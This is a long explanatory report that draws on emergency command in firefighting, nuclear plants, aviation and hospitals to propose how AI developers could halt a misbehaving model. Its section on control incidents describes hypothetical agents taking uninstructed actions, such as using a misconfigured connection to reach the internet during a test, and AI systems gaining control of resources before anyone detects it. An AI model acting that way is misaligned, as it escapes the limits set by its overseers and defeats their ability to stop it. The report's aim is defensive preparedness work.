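# Emergency command in nuclear power, aviation and medicine as a model for AI developers

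## What an emergency command structure is and why AI developers might need one

An emergency command structure is a second chain of authority that an organisation designs in advance and activates when something goes badly wrong. It sets out who takes charge, what signs should prompt them to step in, what they may do without asking permission, and how normal work resumes. Fire services, nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals each have a version. Companies that build the most capable AI systems might need one too. If a system starts doing something nobody intended, the first person to notice may be an engineer on a night shift, and the executive with the authority to stop it may be asleep.

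US responders use the Incident Command System (ICS) for everything from house fires to hurricanes. It was developed in the 1970s after a series of catastrophic fires on the edges of California's towns. *Incident Command System (ICS) 100 Training*, a US government course text, reports that investigators who reviewed the case histories often traced the problems to poor management and rarely to a shortage of resources or failed tactics. Chains of command were unclear, agencies used conflicting codes and terms, and commanders had no predesigned structure for delegating work.

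That history comes from the people who teach the system, and their course text calls ICS "a proven management system" because it has been used for more than 30 years. Long use shows that responders can work with ICS, but the text includes no comparison that would show whether they do better with it than without it.

### How it differs from ordinary management

In an ordinary organisation, authority follows rank, and large decisions go through meetings and approvals. This gives more people a chance to catch mistakes, which is sensible when delay does little harm, but in an emergency the delay itself does damage.

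ICS therefore deliberately separates emergency roles from the everyday hierarchy. Its organisation chart matches no agency's own because confusion over titles and structures had hampered earlier responses, according to *ICS 100*, another US government course. Training and qualifications, not rank, grade or seniority, determine who becomes incident commander, the one person in charge of the response. Someone who is a chief on ordinary days may work under a more junior colleague at a fire. Each responder takes orders from a single supervisor, though anyone may pass information to anyone else.

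Commander is the only position that ICS requires in every incident. The commander is responsible for every function, from tactics to supplies, until they delegate some of them, so someone is always responsible for each task. FEMA's *NIMS Overview for Senior Officials* (2019), a guide from the US federal emergency agency, advises establishing command clearly at the start of an incident. If command later passes to someone else, the new commander is briefed and everyone involved is told of the change.

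The commander's authority should be delegated in writing. The commander takes general direction from the officials who delegated it and answers to them afterwards. Those officials use most of their power before an emergency, when they decide how much authority to delegate, and much less during it. As an exception to the rule of one commander, FEMA allows a "Unified Command", in which several organisations approve objectives jointly, when no single agency has the authority or resources to manage an incident alone.

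Activation is when an organisation formally switches on the emergency structure and its roles take effect. Staff need to practise activating it, which is one reason FEMA recommends using the Incident Command System (ICS) for every incident, including small ones.

### Five features

Five features do most of the work in arrangements of this sort, and an organisation can have some without the others.

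Pre-assigned roles are posts with written duties and a named person on the roster for each, all settled before an emergency. Pre-delegated authority is the power, given in advance to one of those posts, to take a drastic step without approval at the time. For example, the safety officer in the Incident Command System (ICS) mostly advises the commander but may also stop any unsafe act on sight.

Trigger criteria are observable conditions, set in advance, that require someone to call for help, declare an emergency or stop work. For example, a hospital might set a heart rate at which a nurse must call for help. The nurse can then act without first persuading a senior doctor that the patient looks ill enough.

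Under a default-to-safe rule, the safer action happens unless someone shows in time that it is unnecessary, so the operation stops if people are unsure, say nothing or cannot agree. Trigger criteria alone do not prevent indecision, because a criterion may only require staff to call a manager, who may then delay the decision.

People rehearse emergency command in drills. The simplest is a tabletop exercise, in which decision-makers talk through an invented emergency. In more demanding drills, people use the real alarms, telephones and controls.

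### What an AI developer might have to stop

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Four of its activities could need an emergency stop.

A training run produces or alters a model, often over weeks and across thousands of chips. Software feeds the model huge amounts of data or practice tasks and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its results. In the later stages, the model may practise as an agent, taking actions with tools such as a command line, so it can do unwanted things while still in training.

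An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To measure hacking ability, for instance, a developer may put the model in an isolated environment, a set of machines with little or no connection to the outside, and remove the safeguards that would normally make it refuse. If the isolation is flawed, a capable model with few restraints could reach outside systems.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that made it, before public release or without one. Staff may have agents write code or run experiments, sometimes on the same systems that hold the company's other models. After public release, a developer that runs the model on its own machines can still withdraw it, but one that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) cannot recall the copies.

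A safe state is a condition in which people can leave the system while they work out what is wrong, and it depends on the system. For a training run, it might be a pause at the last saved copy. For an agent working inside the company, it might mean halting its processes and revoking its passwords and access keys, including any it has passed to other agents. Restoration, the decision to let the activity start again, is a separate decision that needs its own evidence.

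### Control incidents and near-misses

The US government officially defines these events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance that the national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued in October. The agencies use "super intelligence (SI) agents" to mean systems, built around at least one generative model, that act autonomously in pursuit of a goal, whether or not their abilities are superhuman. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), an article on an industrial security trade site, the guidance is aimed especially at models not yet deployed and those with reduced safeguards.

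The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight. Those limits may be explicit or implicit. The incident may happen during development, evaluation or use, and it counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

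An action is "uninstructed" here if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Suppose an agent taking a coding test finds a badly configured network connection and uses it to reach the internet, against the rules of the test. That is a control incident if the action is significant. If an outsider had planted text telling the agent to do the same thing, the agencies would regard the action as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction also separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An AI system that breaks into another company's computers would cause both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, but a control incident may also involve no hacking, as when the system makes payments that nobody authorised.

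A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If the agent in the example had found the open connection and begun to probe it before a filter cut it off, that would probably count as a near-miss.

These definitions are easier to apply in a report written afterwards than during an incident. In the first hour, nobody may know whether an attacker instructed the agent, and deciding whether an event is "significant" takes judgement. NIST, NSA and CISA leave each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. A developer that waits to classify an event before activating its response could lose the time the response is meant to save.

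### From first sign to safe state

That time can be divided into parts, and different features affect different parts. There is a precedent for this division in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method for analysing how people in a nuclear plant might fail at a necessary action. It models the action using five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, execution and coordination between teams. The functions are based on a review of psychology and human factors research by a team the NRC organised.

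The division below replaces one item in the NRC's, coordination, with convening, which means getting the problem to someone with the power to act. The NRC's purpose is to analyse failure, whereas the concern here is delay. In a company where the person who notices a problem cannot order a stop, finding someone who can adds to the delay.

| Step | What has to happen | Features that should shorten it |
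|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person or a monitoring program registers an abnormal sign | Trigger criteria, in so far as they define what to watch for |
| Recognise | Someone grasps that the sign means an emergency | Trigger criteria; drills |
| Convene | The sign reaches someone with authority to act | Pre-assigned roles; pre-delegated authority |
| Decide | That person chooses what to do | Pre-delegated authority; default-to-safe rules |
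| Carry out | Staff act and confirm that the system is in a safe state | Drills; pre-assigned roles |

If the steps follow one another, the total delay is simply their sum. Take some invented figures. A monitor flags an agent's behaviour after 2 minutes, an engineer needs 10 more to see that the alarm is real, assembling the executives takes 180, their discussion 40 and the shutdown 5. The total is 237 minutes. A monitor twice as fast would save one minute. A default-to-safe rule that halts the agent 30 minutes after recognition, unless someone has shown by then that a halt is unnecessary, would bring the total down to 47, however long the executives took to find their phones:

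delay ≤ detect + recognise + deadline + carry out

Pre-delegated authority could work even better, because an engineer authorised to act alone can halt the agent without convening anyone. But both pre-delegated authority and a deadline depend on someone recognising the emergency. Hospital researchers use the term "afferent limb failure" for cases where the criteria for summoning help are met but nobody does so. The deadline then never starts. An automatic trigger avoids this problem, but it also stops the agent for false alarms.

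Research on AI emergencies has found weaknesses at several of these steps. In July 2025, a study for the research institute RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It urged developers to write escalation protocols, rules for passing a worrying sign to someone with the authority and means to act on it, and to rehearse them regularly. Convening also looks weak. After a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as something still to clarify.

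Poor preparation can also lead responders to shut down more than they need to. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) argues that existing incident-response frameworks do not adequately cover AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. Responders who cannot tell how far a problem extends may suspend everything. That would leave a developer's chips idle and cut off its customers, and a manager who has been through one needless shutdown may hesitate to order the next.

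No command structure can handle some emergencies. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, and command arrangements help least with detection. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Response plans serve the first kind, while the second calls for earlier investment in prevention. Gruetzemacher also observes that despite all the work on prevention, very little addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control.

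### What the evidence can show

Nuclear power, aviation and medicine offer several kinds of evidence on whether emergency command structures work. One kind is written rules, which set out who may do what, and in response to which signs. These rules are the easiest evidence to compare with an AI developer's own documents, but they cannot show that anyone obeys them under pressure.

Trials come closest to showing cause and effect. Hospitals have compared wards with and without rapid-response teams, which any member of the ward staff can call to a deteriorating patient. These trials test the team, criteria and training together, so even a clear result may not show which part produced it.

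Operating records from airlines and nuclear plants show how often people take the prescribed action when it is called for. Drill records add times and error rates, though usually from crews who know they are being tested. Accident investigations reconstruct the minutes in which someone hesitated or deferred to a superior, in more detail than any trial offers. But investigators seldom study emergencies that a good command structure cut short, so accident reports are a poor guide to how often the structure succeeds.

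The material on AI developers is more limited and consists of published policies, a few accounts of exercises, and real events such as OpenAI's handling of the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

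## The written rules of incident command and nuclear plants

The Incident Command System (ICS) consists mostly of rules about people: who leads, who reports to whom and how one leader hands over to another. The rules for US nuclear plants also cover people, along with instrument readings, deadlines and equipment that shuts down the reactor automatically.

### The 1970 fires and FIRESCOPE

Over 13 days in 1970, fires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the agencies cooperated as well as they could, but communication and coordination problems hampered them. The US Forest Service lists unclear chains of command, conflicting terms, incompatible radio systems and supervisors with too many people reporting to them. It says the worst problem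 was probably that commanders left their objectives vague or never stated them.

In 1971 Congress funded Forest Service research into a better system. The research led to FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of California Organized for Potential Emergencies), a programme that brought together federal, state and local agencies. Its designers wanted a system that was flexible enough for an incident of any size, usable on routine days, standard enough for strangers from different agencies to work together, and affordable. They spent several years designing and field-testing it.

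FIRESCOPE also produced a separate coordination system for deciding which fire gets the next available crew when several are burning at once. In 1982 the partners tested it in an exercise called "Top Hat", which simulated multiple major fires at the peak of the season. FIRESCOPE concluded that the exercise had proved the system vital, though it was judging its own work. *The History of FIRESCOPE in California*, published by the state's emergency office, Cal OES, describes how the programme won national recognition in the 1980s and became the model for the National Incident Management System, which the federal government adopted after the September 11 attacks.

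### Who does what, and who answers to whom

ICS divides an emergency into five functions:

- Command sets the objectives and takes overall responsibility.
- Operations does the hands-on work, such as fighting the fire.
- Planning gathers information, tracks crews and equipment, and drafts the plan for the next work period.
- Logistics supplies food, fuel, radios and anything else the responders need.
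- Finance and administration handles costs, contracts and claims.

The commander fills only the posts that the incident requires. Under FEMA's *NIMS Basic* (2006), the person at the next level up performs any function that nobody has activated, and the commander closes posts that are no longer needed. A captain at a car fire may therefore do all five jobs, while a wildfire lasting weeks may need hundreds of people in planning and logistics alone.

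FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* explains that the single-supervisor rule, known as unity of command, is meant to prevent confusion from conflicting instructions. Limiting the span of control, the number of people one supervisor directs, addresses the overloading that the Forest Service described. FEMA traditionally recommended three to seven people per supervisor, ideally five. In its current doctrine, FEMA keeps five as a rule of thumb but accepts that some tasks need a very different ratio.

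The arithmetic shows why a small span still allows a large organisation. If everyone supervises five people, three layers below the commander hold

5 + 25 + 125 = 155 people,

and a fourth layer brings the total to 780. The commander still deals directly with only five of them. The cost is that a message from the bottom layer passes through several people if it follows the chain of command.

### Taking command and handing it over

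The first qualified responder to arrive takes command and keeps it until someone relieves them or the incident ends. The officer on the first fire engine may spend twenty minutes in charge of an incident that later involves several hundred people. This rule removes most of the delay in convening people, because someone with authority to act is already there. It depends on agencies training and certifying enough people that the first to arrive is usually qualified.

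A more senior person who arrives at an incident takes command only after assessing the situation and being briefed by the current commander, face to face if possible. The briefing covers what has happened, the objectives, where the crews are, what help is coming and any limits on the commander's authority. The two then agree on a time for the transfer and announce it. The outgoing commander often stays on in another post, so their knowledge of the first hour remains available.

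A fire that spreads from county land into a national forest might call for Unified Command. Officials from both agencies agree on one set of objectives and one action plan. A single operations chief directs the crews, and each firefighter still has one boss. But ICS relies on the officials to agree, and it sets no deadline after which a safer option takes effect automatically.

ICS also has few criteria of its own for when to activate it. This matters little to a fire service, because somebody usually sees smoke and reports it. But in a nuclear control room, the first sign of trouble may be a few abnormal readings among hundreds, and the operators may not agree on what they mean.

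### How a reactor stops without a decision

A nuclear plant's first response is therefore automatic. A reactor trip, or scram, is a rapid shutdown in which control rods enter the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The general design criteria in Part 50, the NRC's main body of rules for reactors, require a protection system that starts this shutdown automatically before conditions exceed the limits set for the fuel. They also require that no single failure can disable the protection.

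Many plants meet the second requirement with four separate sensor channels for each important measurement, and trip the reactor when any two reach the set limit. A single broken sensor therefore cannot prevent a shutdown or cause one. In a typical pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The trip cuts the current, and the rods fall in within a few seconds. Losing power to the magnets also drops the rods and shuts the reactor down. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, and their procedures require them to do so if the automatic system fails to act when it should.

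A trip ends the chain reaction but does not by itself make the plant safe. Radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power. In a reactor that generates 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 200 megawatts. The rate falls quickly, to between 1 and 2 percent after an hour, but the fuel can still melt if cooling fails. The operators' main job after a trip is to keep water moving through the core.

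The technical specifications, a part of each plant's licence, cover slower problems. They list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs and what the crew must do when some of it does not. If one of two emergency diesel generators breaks down, the NRC's model specifications give the plant 72 hours to repair it, although some plants have approval to take longer. If the repair is not finished by then, the crew must take the reactor out of power operation within 6 hours and bring it to cold shutdown within 36, even if nobody has shown that the plant has become dangerous.

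This rule defaults to the safe option at a deadline, but the plant's owner can ask for an exception. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* covers cases in which enforcing the licence would force an unnecessary shutdown or change in power with no benefit to health or safety. The owner has to argue this to the NRC before the deadline, and if the NRC does not agree, the shutdown goes ahead.

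If a reactor exceeds a safety limit in its licence, the owner must shut it down, review what happened and wait for the NRC to authorise a restart. After an ordinary trip, the plant's own managers can approve the restart once staff have reviewed the cause.

### Four classes of emergency

Most trips are not emergencies. For more serious events, US plants use four classes, each of which brings in more people.

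| Class | Condition of the plant | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety may be declining, or there is a security threat | The plant notifies state and local authorities and the NRC |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may do so | The plant also begins to staff its emergency centres |
| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | The full emergency organisation is at work, and outside authorities prepare to protect the public |
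| General Emergency | Severe core damage has occurred or is imminent, and containment may fail | The plant immediately recommends protective actions, such as evacuation or sheltering |

Hostile action can also lead to the higher classes. A plant may enter the scale at any class, so a sudden severe accident does not have to pass through the lower ones first.

Emergency action levels determine which plant readings correspond to which emergency class. The NRC describes them as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers". The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote a generic set in *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors* (2012), and each plant fills in its own instruments and numbers. The plant's owner must agree on the initial levels with state and local authorities, and must get NRC approval before replacing the whole scheme.

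That makes the triggers hard to weaken quickly, but it also slows improvements. When the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania wanted to adopt a scheme based on the 2012 document, it applied in March 2015 and was still sending supplements in January 2016, according to the NRC's approval letter. The NRC has since added a seventh revision of the generic method to the guidance it accepts, but each plant still has to turn any new method into its own levels.

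### One action level worked through

Electricity is a good example because the pumps that cool a hot reactor depend on it. The grid supplies the plant, and on-site emergency diesel generators take over if the grid fails. Both feed the emergency buses, the electrical connections that distribute power to safety equipment. Meters in the control room show whether each bus is live.

For a plant that is running, or has only recently shut down and is still hot, the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2012 method sets out the following ladder:

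- If the emergency buses lose all power from outside the site for 15 minutes, the crew declares an Unusual Event.
- If only one source of power remains for 15 minutes, so that one more failure would leave the buses dead, it is an Alert.
- If all outside and on-site alternating-current power is gone for 15 minutes, it is a Site Area Emergency.
- If all of it is gone and the crew is unlikely to restore a bus within a number of hours fixed for that plant, or if readings show that the core is not getting enough cooling, it is a General Emergency.

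The thresholds also depend on the state of the reactor. Losing all alternating-current power for 15 minutes is only an Alert when the reactor is in cold shutdown, because the fuel produces less heat and the crew has longer to respond.

Suppose a storm cuts off the grid at 2:00 a.m. and the diesel generators fail to start. The shift manager reads zero volts on every emergency bus. If the buses still have no power at 2:15, the plant meets the criterion for a Site Area Emergency, and the manager must declare one. If it is already clear at 2:05 that no power will return by 2:15, the manager should declare the emergency then. The manager does not need to establish why the diesels failed or estimate how much radiation might escape.

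The 15-minute wait filters out brief interruptions. NRC guidance expects staff to assess the event during the wait, so they do not get another 15 minutes to do so afterwards. If the plant declared an emergency at 2:15, it would have to notify state and local authorities by 2:30 and the NRC immediately afterwards, by 3:15 at the latest.

Some emergencies will not match any line on the chart, so each class includes a level that lets the person in charge declare an emergency based on judgement. That person may declare an emergency that no instrument reading requires, but may not withhold a declaration because a valid reading that meets the criterion seems unimportant.

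### The two 15-minute clocks

These time limits come from Appendix E to Part 50, the minimum requirements for emergency plans, which CustomsMobile reproduces in a copy checked in August 2026. A plant must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after operators have indications that an action level has been exceeded. It must then be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. For a level with no built-in wait, the longest permitted delay is

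15 minutes to declare + 15 minutes to notify = 30 minutes.

The first clock starts when the indications are available to the operators, even if nobody has understood them yet, so slow recognition counts as part of the delay. The rule cannot ensure that a distracted crew looks at the right meter, but an inspector can later use plant records to determine when the clock started.

Appendix E also prohibits operators from treating the 15 minutes as a grace period in which to repair the fault and avoid declaring an emergency. They should try to fix the plant, but they must classify the event at the same time. They may do urgent protective work before the declaration, provided that the delay does not deprive state and local authorities of the chance to protect the public.

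### The shift manager takes charge

The shift manager, the senior person on duty in the control room, is usually the first emergency director. The joint planning criteria that the NRC and FEMA issued in 1980 call for someone in this role on site at all times, with authority to start emergency actions "immediately and unilaterally". These actions include recommending that outside officials evacuate people or tell them to shelter. The manager does not need approval from a plant director or company executive.

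Licensing supports that authority. The NRC requires plants to let only licensed operators and senior operators work the controls, with a narrow exception for trainees and others under supervision. The federal rules on operators' licences, published online in the eCFR, also cover the people a plant designates to direct licensed operators' work. A chief executive without a licence therefore cannot take over the controls.

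An Alert or higher class activates the wider emergency organisation. Engineers and managers staff a technical support centre near the control room, repair teams gather at another location, and staff at a third centre deal with outside authorities. Most of these people have to travel, so plants generally plan for them to arrive over the first 60 to 90 minutes. The NRC now accepts an industry paper on letting staff respond remotely, which could shorten the wait for those who do not need to be on site.

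Once a more senior emergency director is ready, the shift manager hands over that role and concentrates on the reactor. The two make the transfer explicitly, as in ICS. Unlike ICS, a nuclear plant specifies in writing, before the emergency, which posts will take over the role.

The 1980 criteria bar the emergency director from delegating two decisions: whether to notify the authorities responsible for protecting people off the site, and whether to recommend protective actions to them. Plants' own plans commonly add the decisions to classify the emergency and to authorise workers to exceed normal radiation limits. An assistant may fill in the form and make the telephone call, but the director has to make the decision. This keeps staff from each assuming that someone else has warned the county.

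The director has no authority beyond the site boundary. State or local officials, not the company, decide whether to order an evacuation. The rules can require the plant to issue a recommendation within minutes, but the public still depends on those officials to act on it.

### Permission to break the licence

A plant's licence cannot cover every emergency, so federal regulations 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) let staff depart from the licence when following it would leave the public less safe.

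In an emergency, paragraph (x) allows reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or technical specification. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection. Protecting expensive equipment or avoiding a loss of revenue would not justify a departure.

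Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone carries it out. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a notice to plant owners, describes the senior operator as the "lowest ranking individual authorized" to approve it. The plant does not need the NRC's consent first. At a plant that is closing permanently and has removed its fuel from the reactor, a certified fuel handler may approve the departure instead.

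If a plant has lost its normal power supplies and the only quick way to run a cooling pump is through a connection that the technical specifications prohibit, the senior operator on duty can approve the connection on the spot. The plant must report the departure from the specifications to the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour, unless it has already done so as part of an emergency declaration.

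This pre-delegated authority permits a wide range of actions, but only for a narrow purpose. Using it is a personal risk for the operator, because investigators may later decide that a permitted alternative was apparent. An operator who expects to be punished for a reasonable decision may be slow to use the authority. The commissioners saw this problem when they voted on the proposed rule in the early 1980s. NRC records show that Commissioner Roberts wanted the agency to consider the circumstances carefully before taking enforcement action over an emergency departure.

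The NRC has carried the idea into Part 53, its new licensing framework for commercial reactors. The tests in the eCFR text are nearly identical, but either a senior operator or a "generally licensed reactor operator" may approve the action. The latter is a new category, intended for reactors designed to remain safe without human intervention.

### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

Authority is of limited use to an operator who does not know what has gone wrong. Under event-based procedures, the crew first identifies the accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and then opens the instructions for it. This works well when the diagnosis is right, but a crew that misidentifies the accident may follow the wrong instructions, and two simultaneous faults may not match any procedure.

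After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC had plants rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms. These procedures direct operators to keep a few essential functions within limits, whatever the cause of the trouble. The version that Westinghouse and the owners of its reactors developed uses six functions, in order of priority:

1. stopping the chain reaction
2. cooling the core
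3. removing heat through the steam generators
4. protecting the reactor vessel from damaging combinations of pressure and temperature
5. keeping the containment building intact
6. maintaining the right amount of water in the cooling system

After a trip, the crew checks that the reactor has shut down, that the turbine has stopped, that the emergency buses have power and whether emergency cooling has started or is needed. One crew member then repeatedly works through a short decision tree for each safety function, which rates it on a colour scale from green (satisfactory) to red (extreme threat). If a higher-priority function is rated red, the crew leaves its current procedure and starts the one that restores that function.

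If thermometers at the top of the core read above 1,200°F, for example, the core-cooling tree turns red. The crew then tries to get water into the core with the high-pressure pumps. If those fail, they lower the pressure so that other pumps can work. Operators do not have to decide first whether the cause is a broken pipe, a stuck valve or both.

Westinghouse plants still have procedures for particular events, such as a leak from the reactor's cooling water into the steam system, because a correct diagnosis allows a more precise recovery. Crews run the function checks alongside these procedures in case they have diagnosed the event wrongly. This combination looks more useful for an AI developer than a manual of predicted failures, because the developer's staff may be unable to explain why an agent is misbehaving.

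Symptom-based procedures depend on instruments that still work and on designers having chosen the right functions years earlier. Once the core is badly damaged, both become doubtful. Crews then move to severe accident guidelines, which leave more to judgement and generally shift decisions from the control room to the technical support centre. US plants maintain these guidelines under a voluntary industry commitment.

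### The 2025 and 2026 rule revisions

President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The central emergency rules appear to have stayed in place through the first part of that work. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (22 October 2026), an agency announcement, describes a rule on using government test data as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. The main proposal on emergency planning was still pending then.

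The NRC published that proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, in July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* counted 17 measures in the proposal's 553 pages. The NRC's explanation of the emergency-planning measures describes no change to the 15-minute clocks or to paragraphs (x) and (y). The proposal would still treat classification, notification, assessment and protective action as the most essential functions of an emergency plan, and owners would have to evaluate whether any change to those parts made the plan less effective. For changes to several less important parts, they would only have to check that the plan still met the regulations.

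The two 15-minute limits in Appendix E could nevertheless come to apply to fewer plants. In 2023 the NRC created a performance-based alternative to Appendix E for small and novel reactors. This alternative judges plans more by results than by detailed instructions, and the July proposal would open it to every reactor. The 15-minute limits in Appendix E would no longer apply to a large plant that switched, and the speed of its response would depend more on the plan that the NRC approved for it.

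The proposal would also shrink the area where protective action is automatic. Today, when a plant declares a General Emergency, authorities promptly begin protective actions within a planning zone of about 10 miles. The NRC would generally allow a zone of 2 to 10 miles, and one that ends at the site boundary for reactors that produce less than 300 megawatts of heat. It argues that later studies have shown the original 10-mile analysis to be conservative, and that evacuation has its own risks. The agency therefore thinks predetermined action should be reserved for the most severe events, and that officials should decide from actual conditions when they have enough time.

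That is a serious argument against making every safeguard automatic, because precautions can also injure people. But it relies on someone correctly judging how much time is left, and the action levels exist partly because people under pressure judge this badly. The emergency plan would still allow officials to expand a response beyond the zone, but they would have to decide to do so.

The NRC would also stop requiring that people with no direct responsibility for an emergency programme review all of its parts, because it considers this redundant with its own inspections. It would let applicants justify departures from the general design criteria, including the requirement for automatic protection, without seeking a formal exemption. The agency would still have to find the design safe, and the change would not remove automatic shutdown from existing plants, but it would make the requirement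 more negotiable for new ones.

A second proposal, in September, would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff and update the rules for reporting non-emergency events, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). Those rules include the one-hour report of a departure under paragraph (x), so the details of that report may change even if the power to depart does not.

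Comments on the July proposal closed on 31 August. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final rule. In July, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had told Power Magazine that the commission would review the final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027.

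## The written rules of the cockpit and the hospital ward

A nuclear shift manager has 15 minutes to declare an emergency. An airliner 500 feet above the runway, descending at a typical 700 feet per minute, will touch down in about 43 seconds, so aviation's rules are mostly about acting quickly. A hospital patient may get worse over many hours, but the specialists who could help are usually elsewhere in the building, so the ward's rules are mostly about getting them to the bedside.

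### The captain's emergency authority

Every flight has a pilot in command, who on an airliner is the captain. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the captain directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on how to operate it. If an emergency in flight needs immediate action, the captain may break any of the general flying rules in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires. A separate rule for airlines extends this power to company procedures and weather limits.

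If smoke fills the cabin, the captain can turn towards the nearest airport without waiting for a controller's approval. The captain must then tell air traffic control as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, according to *Emergency Procedures* (2015), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under § 91.3, the captain has to send a written report only if the FAA asks for one.

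A captain's authority to deviate from the rules in an emergency is granted in advance, and it is broader than the power to depart from a nuclear plant's licence. The captain needs nobody's approval and does not have to rule out the permitted alternatives first, though the FAA can still ask afterwards whether the emergency justified the deviation.

### Abandoning a landing

In a go-around, the crew stops descending, adds power and climbs away to try again or land elsewhere. Airlines require a go-around when an approach is not "stabilised", and they define that term with numbers a pilot can read off the instruments.

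*Stabilized Approach*, a briefing note from the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, gives widely used criteria for a landing approach. The aircraft must be on the correct path and need only small corrections. Its speed must be between the reference landing speed and 20 knots above it. It must be descending at no more than 1,000 feet per minute, with landing gear and flaps set, engine power suitable and all checklists complete. The crew must meet these criteria by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear conditions. If any criterion is not met at or below that height, they must go around immediately.

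The same two heights appear in the CAA's *AMC1 CAT.OP.MPA.115(a) Approach flight technique*, UK regulatory guidance whose current text took effect in October 2025. The CAA leaves each airline to set its own tolerances for speed and path.

The Flight Safety Foundation advises crews to prepare to go around, rather than assume that they will land unless something is wrong. They should land only if the approach is stable and they can see enough to do so safely. In separate advice, the Foundation tells crews to be ready to abandon the approach if they are unsure of the aircraft's position.

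The rule that pilots must abandon an unstable approach makes safety the default in writing but not in practice. A reactor shuts down by itself if its control rods lose power, but an aircraft keeps descending and lands if its two pilots cannot decide what to do. To abandon the landing, someone has to push the thrust levers forward, and airline records suggest that crews on unstable approaches seldom do.

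### Moving the trigger

One explanation is that pilots consider the criteria unrealistically strict for everyday flying, as Blajev and Curtis (2017) found in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the Flight Safety Foundation. Crews also reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. A rule that forces a go-around from a harmless approach can therefore make the flight more dangerous.

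Blajev and Curtis proposed replacing the single pass-or-fail height with three gates:

| Height above ground | What the crew should have achieved | If they have not |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | Landing gear and flaps set | Continue only if they can be fully stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | Fully stable approach | Continue only if they can be stable by 300 feet |
| 300 feet and below | Still fully stable | Go around without hesitation |

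The monitoring pilot, who is not flying, announces the aircraft's condition at each gate, and the flying pilot has to answer. If the flaps are not set at 1,000 feet, for example, the monitoring pilot says "Flaps" and repeats it at intervals until they are set.

The upper gates depend on how quickly an airliner can slow down. On a normal descent path it covers about 1.67 nautical miles between 1,000 and 500 feet, and it loses roughly 15 knots per mile:

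15 × 1.67 ≈ 25 knots.

An aircraft that should land at 140 knots can therefore pass 1,000 feet at 165 knots and still be stable by 500 feet. Under the older criteria, a crew in cloud would have had to abandon that approach.

The 300-foot gate comes from a worst case. US certification rules allow for engines taking eight seconds to deliver go-around power. An aircraft sinking at 1,500 feet per minute, about twice the normal rate, would lose

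1,500 ÷ 60 × 8 = 200 feet

in that time, which leaves 100 feet to spare. The calculation supports 300 feet as a height from which the aircraft can still climb away. It does not show that crews would obey a lower gate more often, and the project's reviewers wanted an operational trial before the Foundation adopted the change.

AI developers could face the same trade-off. If a trigger keeps halting harmless training runs, staff may learn to ignore it, but a less sensitive trigger leaves less time to act. Blajev and Curtis thought automatic cockpit alerts might help more than any other measure, because they leave a busy crew with less to judge.

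### Who may call a go-around

In 2007, the crew of an Embraer jet was landing in snow with the first officer flying and the captain monitoring. At 80 feet, the captain could not see the end of the runway and said "let's go", meaning go around. The first officer replied that the runway end was in sight and continued the landing, and the aircraft ran off the end.

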